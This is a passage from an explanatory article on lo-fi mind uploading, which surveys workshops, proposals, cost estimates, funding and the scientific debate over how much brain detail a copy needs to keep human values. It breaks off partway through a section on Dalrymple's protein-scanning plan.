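# Lo-fi uploading: how much of a brain must be copied to keep its values

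## What lo-fi uploading means

Lo-fi uploading is a proposal to copy a human mind onto a computer without recording its brain in full biological detail. The copy, or upload, would come either from a coarse scan of the brain's structure or from a model trained on recordings of a living brain and its owner's behavior. Neuroscientists and AI safety researchers discussed the idea under this name at workshops in 2023 and 2024. Software modelled directly on human brains might share human values without anyone having to write those values down. Many of these researchers had come to expect advanced AI soon, possibly well before anyone could finish a full-detail copy, and much of their interest came from the chance that a less detailed copy could be ready earlier. Such a copy would be worth making only if it kept those values, so the proposal depends on how much of a brain can be left out without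 losing them.

### What there is to copy

Neurons are the cells that carry most of the brain's signals. A neuron collects input from other cells and, when it has collected enough, fires a short electrical pulse (a spike) down a thin fibre called an axon. A synapse is the contact where one neuron passes a signal to the next. Most synapses work by releasing a chemical, and some are much stronger than others. A human brain has billions of neurons and trillions of synapses. Its connectome is the map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses.

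A brain is more than this wiring. Its synapses change with use, and the lasting changes by which it learns are called synaptic plasticity. Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine, alter how whole groups of neurons respond. A connectome is a snapshot, so it shows some results of past learning but not the rules by which the synapses will change next. Electron microscopy, the usual way to make a connectome, also captures very little about which transmitters, receptors and ion channels a cell has (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025).

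Even snapshots are scarce. By their count, complete connectomes existed in 2025 only for small animals, such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. In the mouse, researchers had densely reconstructed one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. In humans, they had reconstructed a piece of cortex of about the same size and fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

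### Emulation and simulation

The full-detail version of uploading, which is older than the lo-fi one, is called whole brain emulation. An emulation is a computer model of a particular brain that reproduces what that brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out the standard procedure in *Whole Brain Emulation*, after a workshop in Oxford the year before. Someone scans a brain in fine detail, software turns the scan into a model, and a computer runs the model, which should behave essentially like the original.

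The word "emulation" makes a specific demand here. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a system by its state x(t), which moves from one moment to the next by a rule f, given inputs I, and which yields outputs O by a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system *simulates* the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It *emulates* the first only if its internal rule is also f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

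Probably no model of a brain would meet the strict definition. Brains are plausibly chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting state would grow until the model and the original diverged. But brains are also noisy, and people still think coherently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's error need only be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the model does is something the original might have done. This standard allows some imprecision, though probably much less than a lo-fi scheme would need.

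Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that there is none. The diary contains far too little information to determine what the writer's brain was like.

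### The 2008 levels of detail

The hope of emulating a brain without modelling every atom rests on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation: in some systems the large-scale behaviour does not depend on the small-scale details, so a model can leave them out. For example, a programmer can emulate an old computer by reproducing what happens to the bits and ignoring the currents in the circuits. Turbulent fluid allows no such shortcut, because the small eddies affect the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains are like turbulence at every scale. If brains are more like computers, there is some level of detail below which a modeller does not need to go.

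To discuss where that level lies, they adapted a list of eleven levels from John Fiala, a workshop participant. From level 4 on, each level includes everything in the level above it.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and its processing at a high level, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Brain areas as modules, joined by wiring common to the species |
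| 3 | Analog network population | Neurons or groups of neurons, by their average activity |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Firing properties of neurons and the changing states of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each cell |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and levels of gene expression |
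| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins join into larger units |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those units sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | Positions and random behaviour of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

A model at the top of the ladder needs little data or computing power, but its builder has to understand what the parts of the brain compute. Near the bottom, the physics is simpler and the builder needs less insight, but the model needs enormous amounts of data and computing power.

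In an informal poll, the workshop's participants generally favoured levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about less detailed models, and two thought a first emulation might need elements from levels 8 or 9. The participants thought that reaching levels 4 to 6 would require a scanner able to resolve blocks of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, fine enough to follow the thinnest axons, which are about 50 nanometres across. People now call an upload hi-fi if it is made from such a scan and models every neuron and synapse.

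The vote was by show of hands, and the participants disagreed about the reasons. Fiala thought that a model needs at least level 4 to capture what is specific to an individual's brain, and probably level 6 or deeper to capture everything that ion channels and other molecular machinery contribute to the brain's computation. Others thought that capturing individual properties requires at least level 5.

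Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who had also taken part, later denied that the 2008 document was a roadmap at all. In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview by the AI safety research institute MIRI, he said the document dealt almost exclusively with acquiring structural data. It did not explicitly address system identification, the problem of working out what an unknown system does from the available evidence. In Koene's view, that problem must be solved before anyone can say what level of detail an emulation needs.

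No later poll has settled the matter. Zanichelli and colleagues still list which biological details are necessary as a central unresolved question, one they think only experiments can answer. They also replace the single ladder with seven separate scales: accuracy of the connections, share of the brain's neurons included, variety of cell types, plasticity, realism of each neuron, neuromodulation, and resolution in time. These scales describe lo-fi proposals better because a copy can be high on one and low on another. For example, it might have an excellent wiring diagram but no ability to learn.

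### Two things called lo-fi

The idea of settling for less detail was circulating before the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds early-stage technology, gathered people around it. In January 2023, sixteen researchers met for two hours to discuss what neurotechnology could do for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human intentions. Their write-up, *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, contrasts a bottom-up strategy, which starts from synapses and scales up to a brain, with a top-down one, which measures a whole living brain at low resolution. Functional MRI, for instance, has a resolution of about a millimetre and about a second. That is far too coarse to distinguish single neurons, but researchers had already used it to reconstruct in words some of what people were seeing or hearing.

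The phrase "lo-fi approaches to uploading" appears a few months later in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the account of a two-day meeting of thirty researchers in Oxfordshire. The meeting's projects already took different approaches. One group wanted to find the simplest organism or slice of tissue that could be uploaded, and the scan resolution at which its memories survive. Another planned to delete information from artificial neural networks, whose correct behaviour is known, and see how much function machine learning could restore. Both groups wanted to know how coarse or incomplete a scan could be. The Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads group instead planned to film a mouse for its whole life and train a network on the result.

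In May 2024, more than sixty people attended a second workshop, held in Berkeley. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, sorts their ideas into four pathways: hi-fi, lo-fi, brain-computer interfaces, and "prosocial" approaches that would build particular human traits into AI. In one place he describes lo-fi work as building whole-brain models from partial data, brain samples, animal models or advanced technology, a definition that could cover nearly anything. The talks he lists under lo-fi include one on scaling up electron microscopy to entire mouse brains, which is one of the most hi-fi approaches. He uses the term more narrowly when describing Foresight's grants, where a lo-fi emulation is a model generated from extensive data on an organism's behaviour, its neural activity, or both, and the aim is a "good-enough model of the brain".

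The label covers two procedures. Coarse-scan uploading uses the same method as whole brain emulation but works from a poorer scan, with lower resolution, some molecules unlabelled and some tissue missing. Recording-trained uploading starts from neural recordings, which measure a living subject's brain activity over time, rather than from anatomy. It applies machine learning to these recordings, together with video, sound and other traces of behaviour.

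In *Lo-fi Approaches for Uploading*, Mitelut presents the kind trained on recordings as a possibly shorter-term goal than recording every neuron in an animal's nervous system. He had been capturing weeks of natural behaviour from rodents at New York University, and he proposes a Turing test of whether the model's behaviour is accurate enough to pass for the animal's. Gwern had earlier suggested, in *WBE and DRL*, using human brain activity as a training signal for neural networks, a middle way between emulating a brain and training an AI from scratch. *Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems* ("ems" are emulated people) goes further. It argues that since language models turned out fairly human-like despite their alien architecture, a network shaped roughly like a human brain and trained on data from brain implants should be the fastest route to a human-level AI with human values.

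Scanning at the level of synapses is destructive and happens after death. Even a coarse scan might contain traces of memories that the subject never spoke of, but researchers would still have to work out how the dead tissue behaved when it was alive. A recording shows living behaviour directly and can leave the subject unharmed, but it holds only what the brain did while the instruments were on. By the definitions above, a model trained on behaviour alone is a simulation, however convincing it is. Mitelut intends the model to predict neural activity as well, which puts some constraint on its inner workings, but how far this makes it an emulation is an open question. Foresight's documents use the term "lo-fi whole brain emulation" in either case.

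Lo-fi and hi-fi methods can be combined. At the 2024 workshop, Aurelia Song of Nectome, a brain preservation company, suggested combining a model trained on functional MRI with one built from a connectome. Rao lists lo-fi functional data among the things a hi-fi project could use.

### What the 2024 workshop thought it would cost

The Berkeley participants also put prices and dates on the pathways.

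| Pathway | Subject | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-fi | Human | $2–4 billion | about 10 years |
| Lo-fi | Mouse | $20 million or more | 4 years |
| Lo-fi | Macaque | $100 million | 5–6 years |
| Lo-fi | Human | $1–2 billion | 7 years |

Rao calls these "ballpark estimates", good only for comparison, and adds that the participants did not all agree on them. The estimates for lo-fi and hi-fi human uploads are closer than the names suggest. Where the two ranges come closest, a lo-fi human upload costs the same $2 billion as a hi-fi one and arrives three years sooner. The large savings are in the animal work, where a lo-fi project would begin anyway.

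The working groups' own estimates make the comparison even less certain. The lo-fi group expected to spend $5–10 million on mouse studies, at most half the amount in the table, but allowed up to 20 years for "comprehensive human modeling". Counting from the workshop, a lo-fi human upload would arrive in 2031 on the table's schedule, or as late as 2044 on the group's. The hi-fi group expected human data in 5 to 15 years. Rao's fuller table lists about five years for constructing the first hi-fi emulation as well as the ten for research and development, but it is unclear from the table whether the two periods overlap. On these numbers, lo-fi uploading could arrive several years before hi-fi or a decade after it.

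Part of the spread in the estimates may come from people estimating different things. A comprehensive model of a human being is harder to build than a model that behaves acceptably, and the seven-year figure is for a plan whose stated modelling goal was "safe behavior". The estimates mean little without a definition of what the copy is supposed to keep.

### What the copy should keep

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished several kinds of success in brain emulation. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of humans, without being a copy of any particular person. An "individual" emulation resembles one brain more than any other and retains most of that brain's memories and skills. They also described copies that could take over a person's social role, copies that are conscious, and copies that count as the same person continuing to live, but they set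 these last three aside as poorly understood. For lo-fi uploading, the useful division is between a person's memories, that person's character and values, and the values that most people share.

Memories seem the hardest to copy. What someone saw on a particular afternoon left a trace only in that person's brain, so if the scan or recording misses it, no other source can supply it. The diary model therefore fails to reproduce memories that the diary didn't record.

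Character and values leave more evidence. A cautious or generous person shows the trait many times a year in front of witnesses, so even a patchy record will contain several examples. Sandberg and Bostrom mention a personalised Turing test, in which people who know the subject cannot tell the copy's answers from the original's. Passing it would be impressive, but would not quite show that the copy had kept the subject's values. For that, the copy must choose as the subject would, for the same reasons, in new situations as well as the familiar ones friends tend to ask about.

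For AI safety, it may not matter whose values the copy has, as long as they are recognisably human. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* defines an emulation as a program that behaves "truly as a human" even over long timescales, without referring to any particular person. At the 2024 workshop, Maria Avramidou of Oxford argued that successful emulations should have the same values as biological humans, so nobody would need to specify an initial set.

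There are decent reasons to think this goal needs the least detail. If most people share a value, a modeller can pool evidence about it from many subjects and fill the gaps in one with data from another. The modeller also has more room for error, because many different minds would count as having ordinary human values, while only one has a given person's memories. And much of the brain's layout is common to the species, so the modeller need not start from nothing. At the 2023 workshop, Roman Bauer of the University of Surrey proposed building a standard "blueprint" brain and adjusting it to individuals using data such as EEG, the recording of electrical activity from the scalp. The adjustment might hardly matter to someone who wants only the shared values.

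*Shouldn't We Just Superimitate Low-Res Uploads* takes this idea to its extreme. It starts from a suggestion to train a very large network to predict brain activity. Lisa Thiergart, an alignment researcher, had doubted that the result would be any better aligned than existing AI. The reply is that the network "only" has to approximate the brain's preferences, not the whole brain. One could extract a model of the person's preferences from the network and have a powerful optimiser of any design pursue them. A commenter, who would prefer exact uploads, answers that human beings do not have such well-defined preferences, and that treating their data as if they did would probably lead to "monstrous goodharting", in which the optimiser exploits flaws in the measure at the expense of what people care about.

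That objection is strong against extracting preferences and handing them to something else. It is weaker against a copy that keeps making decisions in the same muddled way people do. Such a copy still needs whatever machinery produces human decisions, and Fiala's two remarks from 2007 have different implications for how detailed it must be. He tied level 4 to the specificity of individual brains, so a copy of nobody in particular might be coarser. But the ion channels and molecular signals that led him to level 6 or deeper take part in the computing that every human brain does. If human values depend on that machinery, a copy of nobody in particular needs it as much as a copy of a particular person does.

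## The case for learning a mind from recordings and behaviour

Someone who wants to learn a mind from recordings can agree that ion channels and molecular signals take part in every human decision, and still deny that a copy has to contain them. On this view, the details of a brain matter only because of their effect on what the brain does, so a neural network that did the same things by other means would lack nothing important. The lo-fi working group at the 2024 Berkeley workshop took this view. According to Rao, its members planned to imitate a subject's behaviour with machine learning and to capture the subject's internal organisation in general terms, without mechanistic models of the brain's parts.

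Advocates also argue that although nobody could record one person for long enough to learn a human mind from scratch, a model that has already learned from many people might need only enough new data to distinguish one person from the others. If so, most of the work could be done once for everyone, and each further copy would take little more.

### From many brains to one

In 2018 Gwern suggested treating each brain as one draw from a distribution of brains that all run much the same algorithm in slightly different ways. He sketched a training method based on meta-learning, which prepares a network to learn new cases quickly. Researchers would show the same images to many people and record their brains. They would adjust the network slightly so that its internal activity better matched one person's recordings, then repeat this with the next person. After many rounds, the network should need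 only a little data to match someone new. Gwern's aim in 2018 was to learn the shared algorithm, and he did not much care about any particular brain.

Gwern's later proposal, *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, does aim at particular people, and argues that people differ less than their wiring suggests. All human brains grow from nearly identical genomes, then learn about the same world and how to do similar things. Personal identity survives large changes in most of the brain, though it is very sensitive to damage in certain regions, such as the prefrontal cortex. No two people have the same connections, but two artificial networks can also share no parameters and still be almost the same once their units are reordered. Gwern puts the difference between two people at a few million letters of DNA and a few megabytes of personal history. He offers these numbers in passing, without a derivation,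 though much depends on them.

Neuroscientists have carried out a small version of this plan in mice. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a foundation model, which is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to particular uses. The researchers trained it on recordings from the visual cortices of several mice. SynBioBeta's *Digital Twins of Mouse Brains Could Rewrite Neuroscience* reports that the training data covered more than 900 minutes of brain activity from eight mice. The researchers showed them action films such as *Mad Max* because mice have blurry vision and respond strongly to motion. The researchers then adapted the shared model to each mouse with very little extra data.

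An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, explains why pooling recordings from different animals can work even though researchers can never record the same neuron in two animals. Neurons fire in collective patterns, and researchers can recover these patterns from completely different samples of the cells involved. The patterns are also much the same across individuals, so researchers can combine recordings from many animals. They are often similar across related tasks too, but neuroscientists cannot predict when they will be.

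All this concerns how mice see films, which is very different from a person's character. *Thoughts on Uploading*, an essay by a neuroscientist who now works on AI, argues that building a system that mimics someone's behaviour seems "relatively straightforward, perhaps even easy", up to about 80 percent. Going further means transferring the person's memories of particular events, which seems much harder, though the essay finds no fundamental obstacle. The 80 percent would be enough for a copy that only has to keep ordinary human values if it included those values, but the essay does not define what the figure measures.

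### Building the model

First, cameras and microphones record the subject's daily life while implants or a scanner take synchronized measurements of brain activity. *Towards foundation models of naturalistic collective social‑neural dynamics* shows the scale possible in mice. It describes 17 groups of three or four animals that lived in an enriched enclosure for a week, under continuous video, while wireless devices recorded their neurons. Choosing an instrument is harder in humans, because electrodes can follow single neurons but reach only a tiny fraction of them, while functional MRI covers the whole brain but too coarsely to show individual ones.

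Next, the modeller chooses an architecture, the layout of the network before training. One option is the transformer, the design behind most language models, which predicts the next item in a sequence. The Enigma Project at Stanford, led by the neuroscientist Andreas Tolias, trains transformers of about a billion parameters on simultaneous recordings of what an animal sees, how its neurons respond and what it does. Another option is to divide the network into parts that correspond to brain regions. A layout closer to the brain's should need less data, because the network doesn't have to learn how functions are divided between regions.

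Training then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to make a single number as small as possible. This number is the loss. For a model that predicts both behaviour and brain activity, it can take this form:

L(θ) = L_behaviour(θ) + λ · L_neural(θ)

L_behaviour(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(b_t | h_t)

L_neural(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(n_t | h_t)

Here b_t is what the subject did at moment t, and n_t is the brain activity recorded at that moment. The history h_t contains what the subject had perceived and done by then, along with the earlier brain activity. The network assigns a probability p_θ to each possible action and each possible reading, and the loss is larger when the network assigns a low probability to what happened. The modeller sets the weight λ. If λ is zero, only the behaviour term remains, and the method becomes behavioural cloning, which trains a model to do what its subject did in the same situation.

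Behavioural cloning cannot distinguish between two models that act alike for different reasons. Suppose a man hands in every lost wallet he finds. One model represents him as caring about the owner, and another represents him as caring about who might be watching. Because he was always on camera, someone might always have been watching, so both models predict every recorded action equally well.

The neural term can distinguish the two models if their motives involve different brain activity. Suppose both have a behaviour loss of 0.2 per decision, but the correct model has a neural loss of 1.1 and the other, which keeps predicting activity that never appears, has 1.5. With λ at 0.5, the total losses are 0.75 and 0.95, so training favours the model with the right motive. The motive would affect what the copy did if it later found a wallet with nobody around.

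In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, the behaviour term fits the outputs O, while the neural term also fits a low-resolution measurement of the internal state x. The neural term therefore moves the network part of the way from simulation towards emulation, and how far depends first on the instruments. If the two motives differ only in which cells fire within the same cubic millimetre, functional MRI will give nearly the same reading for both, and the neural term will not distinguish them.

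It also depends on how the network uses what it learns. A large network could learn to predict the scanner's readings with one set of units and produce its actions with another. Its neural predictions would then be accurate but would not help explain its actions. A modeller can prevent this by making the network compute each action from the brain activity it has predicted, but then the network cannot use anything the scanner did not record.

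Setting λ involves a similar trade-off. If it is too low, the brain data barely affects training. If it is too high, the network uses its capacity to fit whatever produces the most signal, which may have little to do with choices.

After training, the copy has to run without its subject. The network produces an action, a simulated body carries it out, and the simulated surroundings supply the next sights and sounds. The Champalimaud Foundation's *Foundation Models for Behaviour* research programme aims to build models of whole-brain control in virtual or robotic bodies, using neural and behavioural data from several sources. Running is harder than training in one respect, because the copy generates its own history h_t instead of receiving it from a real animal. An early mistake therefore becomes part of the input to every later prediction.

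Finally, the modeller tests the copy on a kind of problem that was absent from training. Testing it on random held-out minutes of the recording would be too easy, because a model trained on hundreds of a mouse's runs through a maze can predict the next run without having learned much about the mouse. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched*, the post that announced the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, also calls for tests with controlled perturbations. Researchers might silence a group of neurons in the animal, do the equivalent in the model, and compare the results. The Berkeley group had listed such causal interventions among its measures of success. They are a good test of whether the copy behaves like the animal for the same reasons, because models that agree under normal conditions can respond differently when disturbed.

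### How the proposals differ

The proposals differ most in how much brain data they use, and the Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads project of 2023 would have trained on none. As Foresight Institute describes the plan, the group would build a "virtual twin" of a mouse by inferring the structure of an artificial network from lifelong video and sound recordings of the animal. It would then scan the mouse's connectome to verify that the twin and the animal were functionally equivalent. It would also test behaviour by giving the same new tasks to a two-year-old mouse and its twin. The group estimated the cost at about $10 million.

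Using the connectome as a check is hard because someone would first have to work out how the wiring produces behaviour, which is the kind of neuroscience the project was meant to avoid. The scan could still support a weaker check of whether the connections inferred from video resemble the real ones. *Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads* (2023), a separate summary from the Foresight Institute, mentions scanning only selected parts at high resolution to limit the amount of data. It lists Gwern and Jacob Cannell, an independent researcher, among those interested in joining.

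Mitelut's rodent emulator uses both terms of the loss. He plans to add electrical recordings from the brains of freely moving rodents to his records of their behaviour, and to train a network of the kind used for language models on both. Rao says he is considering whether modelling the neural dynamics might be enough, without extensive research into mechanisms. He studies agency and is largely interested in spontaneous activity, so he has a reason to prefer open spaces to the usual experiment, in which a restrained animal responds to stimuli the experimenter presents. His work under a Foresight grant also included evaluating models of the animals' rewards and values, and examining adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Both are directly relevant to whether a copy keeps its subject's values.

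The fMRI route proposed by Aurelia Song of Nectome relies on coarser brain data but could use living people. Functional MRI produces a video of activity across the brain, and Song proposes training a video model to continue it. She points to weather prediction, where foundation models have done well. The comparison is encouraging because forecasters do not track individual air molecules either. But the scanner merges thousands of neurons into each reading, so the video may lack the differences that a person's choices depend on. Song's other route, which starts from a connectome, would supply that fine structure, so she suggests combining the two.

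Patrick Mineault, of the Montreal AI institute Mila, addresses how much data there is. He estimates that a million hours of neural recordings correspond to about a trillion tokens, the units in which developers measure training data, and that this may be close to the right amount for training a foundation model of the brain. A million hours is 3.6 billion seconds, so he is counting

10¹² tokens ÷ (3.6 × 10⁹ seconds) ≈ 280 tokens per second.

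280 tokens a second is very little data for a brain. If each token stood for one spike and neurons fired once a second on average, it would cover 280 neurons. Under this estimate, the model would therefore have to assemble a whole brain from a vast number of samples, each covering a tiny part of it.

A million hours is also about 114 years, longer than almost anyone lives, so a human dataset of this size has to come from many people. Someone who wore a recording device for eight hours a day for a year would contribute about 2,900 hours, or 0.3 percent of the total. Recording a mouse continuously for two years would give about 17,500 hours, so reaching a million would take 57 mice. To use such a dataset for uploading, a model would have to learn from many subjects and then be specialised to one. Mineault has a different purpose. He wants virtual brains on which neuroscientists can experiment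 quickly, with every internal state visible and fewer animals harmed.

### Gwern's modular scheme

Gwern's proposal, the most detailed, begins with the problems in the data. A brain contains far more information than an image or a video. Whole-brain measurements don't resolve single neurons, while the most detailed recordings may cover only one. Most datasets also contain only one kind of measurement per subject, with single-cell recordings from one mouse, EEG from another and connectome slices from a third. Sometimes this is unavoidable, since researchers who kill a mouse pup to scan its brain cannot also record that mouse in old age. Some brain regions have hardly any data from any subject. The brain's specialised regions also have long-range connections, which would be hard for a model to learn from scratch.

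Gwern expects that one large network trained on all of this data would fail, producing nonsense for whole brain regions. *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads* therefore divides the job by region. An AUNN, a type of network he had proposed earlier, takes the index of an item in a dataset and outputs the item. In the modular version, the network also receives a label for the brain region and a label for the subject, so it can model one region in one individual while sharing what it learns across all regions and individuals.

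Each module has a local loss for predicting the raw data from its own region. The modules pass compressed summaries of their activity to one another, and global losses measure how well they jointly predict a target such as an EEG trace, an fMRI recording, an IQ score, personality questionnaire results or a choice the person made. If nobody knows how two regions connect, training searches for connections that make the modules together produce the right EEG. A penalty on long-range communication keeps those connections sparse, as they are in the brain.

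This scheme combines recordings with partial scans, and extends the two-term loss to a case in which every subject supplies a different fragment. The modeller can replace a module with a good biological simulation of the corresponding region when one becomes available. The model's uncertainty could show which region to scan next. To copy a particular person, Gwern would first train on as many subjects and kinds of data as possible, then add whatever global measurements of that person were available, and then scan the most informative regions until the money ran out. As the general model improved, each person would need less scanning.

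Gwern admits that he is "furiously handwaving" about the global losses. Training normally works by calculating how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, but this calculation isn't available for many of these measurements. He suggests reinforcement learning, which finds improvements by trial and error, or running the modules over many time steps and correcting the whole sequence. Neither is easy with a questionnaire score, because a single number must guide the changes to every module. He also arranges the modules so that signals flow one way, with two-way connections to be approximated over successive time steps. This is a large simplification, because brain regions constantly send signals back and forth.

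### Too little data, too few situations

The participants in Berkeley themselves named two technical weaknesses of lo-fi uploading. Rao's table of risks lists "lack of data" first, then the difficulty of covering all the relevant tasks and behaviours well enough for the copy to cope with unfamiliar ones.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, also identifies data as the main barrier to better emulations, ahead of hardware and algorithms. In its comparison, neuroscientists want hour-long colour films but have a few minutes of blurry monochrome footage that covers barely one percent of the scene. Advocates answer that much of the shortage comes from scattered data and slow methods. Mineault thinks researchers can combine recordings from different animals by mapping each animal's activity into a common space, where corresponding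 patterns line up. In 2018, Gwern expected consumer virtual-reality headsets with eye tracking to help, because they could collect thousands of hours of data on what people look at.

Some of this pooling has now happened. *The Neural Pile* brings together 476 billion tokens of spiking activity, nearly half of Mineault's trillion, although the two counts may not define a token in the same way. About 441 billion come from rodents and 34 billion from primates, whereas a dataset for copying a human would ideally be mostly primate. The project page for *OmniMouse*, a model of the mouse visual cortex, describes neural datasets as smaller, more fragmented and less diverse than the text and image datasets that made other foundation models possible. Another few hundred billion tokens from mice would fix the problem of size but add little diversity.

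That lack of diversity means the recordings cover too few situations. A person may face a serious moral choice only a handful of times in their life, probably while their brain isn't being recorded. Advocates can reply that somebody else's recordings will contain a similar case, and that activity patterns often carry over between related tasks. They can add that brain activity gives more evidence per moment than behaviour does. Someone who decides not to lie produces no visible action, but the deliberation may show up in the recording.

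These replies are fairly good if the copy only has to hold widely shared values. They are weaker for copying an individual, because the pooled model will fill the gap with what people usually do, and the result will look plausible even if it is wrong. Pooling also fails when the same thing is missing from everyone. Gwern points out that other brains cannot help reconstruct a region that nobody has recorded in them either. The same applies to situations. No one has yet lived as software that can copy itself, so no recording shows how a decent person handles it.

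Most of the evidence so far on how well existing models handle unfamiliar situations comes from experiments on mouse vision. Supporters of scanning argue that a brain's structure is better evidence of how it would respond to situations it never encountered than any record of its activity.

### The grants and the mouse prize

Participants at the 2023 workshop voted on which projects should receive development money, and Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads did not win any. The awards of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000 went to a survey of scanning methods, a plan to upload the simplest possible set of neurons, and a map of brain-computer interfaces for AI safety.

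Larger sums followed the same year, when Foresight Institute opened a programme of AI safety grants and named "lo-fi" uploading in the call. It expected to spend $1–1.2 million a year across three areas, which also included computer security and simulations of many interacting AI systems. The institute's *Fund the science and technology of the future* puts the awards since August 2023 at $2–5 million a year, with single grants of $10,000 to $100,000. The institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) gives higher figures of $4.5–5.5 million a year and more than $300,000 for some grants.

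Only part of this went to lo-fi uploading. Of the three grantees who presented their work in Berkeley, only Mitelut was learning from recordings. Logan Collins was developing an X-ray method for scanning brains, and Roman Bauer was simulating how a brain grows from a single cell. At the 2025 rates, the $10 million mouse project would have used the programme's entire budget for about two years.

The aims also shifted. A later call from Foresight Institute invites proposals to fine-tune AI models on neural and behavioural data, so that they behave more safely and are more compatible with humans. This is closer to Gwern's 2018 idea of using brain data as a training signal than to copying a person, although Foresight still lists whole brain emulation among the subjects it funds.

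Mitelut's work has moved in a similar direction. He founded a British start-up, Netholabs, to automate the recording of brains and behaviour. According to his profile in the directory of PL Network, a network of technology companies, Netholabs seeks to develop the first rodent digital twins. The company's own entry there gives its ultimate goal as scaling laws for whole brain emulation and human mind uploading, meaning rules for how much better a copy gets as the data and the model grow. By August 2026, Netholabs's home page instead presented the company as building general intelligence "at biological efficiency", with more efficient AI and more capable robots as near-term products. The page still listed Foresight among its partners.

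In 2024 the Foresight Institute announced that it would launch a $1 million Lo-Fi WBE Mouse Brain Prize and promised details of the rules and advisory board in the coming months. It was also seeking donors for a proposed $20 million programme of fast grants and a grand prize for whole brain emulation (WBE). There is no public sign that the mouse competition ever opened. In 2026 the institute's website listed two annual prizes, one for nanotechnology and one for usable security, but no mouse prize.

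Foresight Institute kept bringing the researchers together. At its *Neurotechnology Workshop* (2025), Ann Kennedy of the Scripps Research Institute spoke about distilling an animal's behaviour into a model through forecasting, and Talmo Pereira spoke about measuring and modelling behaviour to understand the brain. Tolias also presented. His group at Stanford is building much of what a lo-fi upload would need, but as a general-purpose tool for understanding how brains work.

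## The case for scanning the brain's fine structure

A model trained on recordings can only extrapolate what its subject would do in situations the recordings don't cover. David Dalrymple, a computer scientist who once led an effort to study the whole nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, thinks a detailed enough scan would remove most of the guesswork. He would preserve a brain after death, map its wiring and the proteins that make the wiring work, and calculate from the map how the brain would behave.

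Dalrymple, known online as "davidad", presented this plan at Foresight Institute's Oxfordshire workshop in *Rethinking uploading given 10 year AI timelines* (2023). He later defended it in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a written dialogue with Sandberg, Thiergart and a host. He had called it the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. The plan is hi-fi in that it includes every neuron and synapse, but it leaves out most of a cell's chemistry, and its cheapest version would also leave out most of the proteins.

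### What fast thinking rules out

The argument for ignoring so much chemistry starts with how fast people can react to what they see, which is in a fraction of a second. The signal passes through many neurons in turn, so each neuron must respond faster still. Chemicals diffusing through fluid can't get far in that time, because diffusion time grows with the square of the distance. A small molecule crosses the gap at a synapse, about 20 nanometres, in roughly half a microsecond. Travelling 20 micrometres, about the width of a cell body, is a thousand times as far and takes a million times as long, or roughly half a second.

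During a fast thought, chemical signals can do little more than cross synapses, so the rest of the signalling has to be electrical. Electrical signals need a voltage difference, which Dalrymple finds in living tissue only across membranes, the thin fatty films that enclose cells. He concludes that all the processing involved in thought depends on what happens in membranes and synapses.

If he is right, a scanner can ignore the chemical marks on DNA, the networks by which genes regulate one another, and the microtubules that stiffen cells. It would still need to record ion channels and voltages. That is roughly level 5 of the 2008 ladder, in the middle of the range that most of the Oxford participants favoured.

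### The proteins in the membrane

The scan has to show how densely each kind of protein is packed throughout the membranes, as well as the brain's shapes and connections. Dalrymple calls it "highly unwarranted" to conclude that a map of shapes and connections is enough. Proteins embedded in the membranes carry out much of the brain's signaling. Receptors turn an arriving chemical into an electrical signal, ion channels build the signal into a spike and then end it, and other proteins release the chemical that carries the message to the next cell. Dalrymple expects at least dozens of kinds of protein to differ enough to matter. Some excite a cell and some inhibit it, some act faster than others, and they respond to different ions. Two synapses of identical shape could pass on quite different signals if one had twice as many receptors.

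As a way round this, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested that the human brain may have only a few hundred types of cell, and that all cells of one type may behave in much the same way at every synapse. If so, we could identify a cell's type from its shape and predict its behaviour from its type. Dalrymple doubts this because learning can change two cells of the same type in different ways. He thinks much of what a person remembers lies in the relative densities of receptors at different synapses.

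He would look for the proteins with expansion microscopy. A technician embeds preserved tissue in a gel that swells, so that the tissue's parts move evenly apart and a light microscope can distinguish details it would otherwise blur together. Fluorescent tags then mark particular proteins in different colours. There are more proteins than distinguishable colours, so each protein needs a barcode. Dalrymple had thought of two ways to make one:

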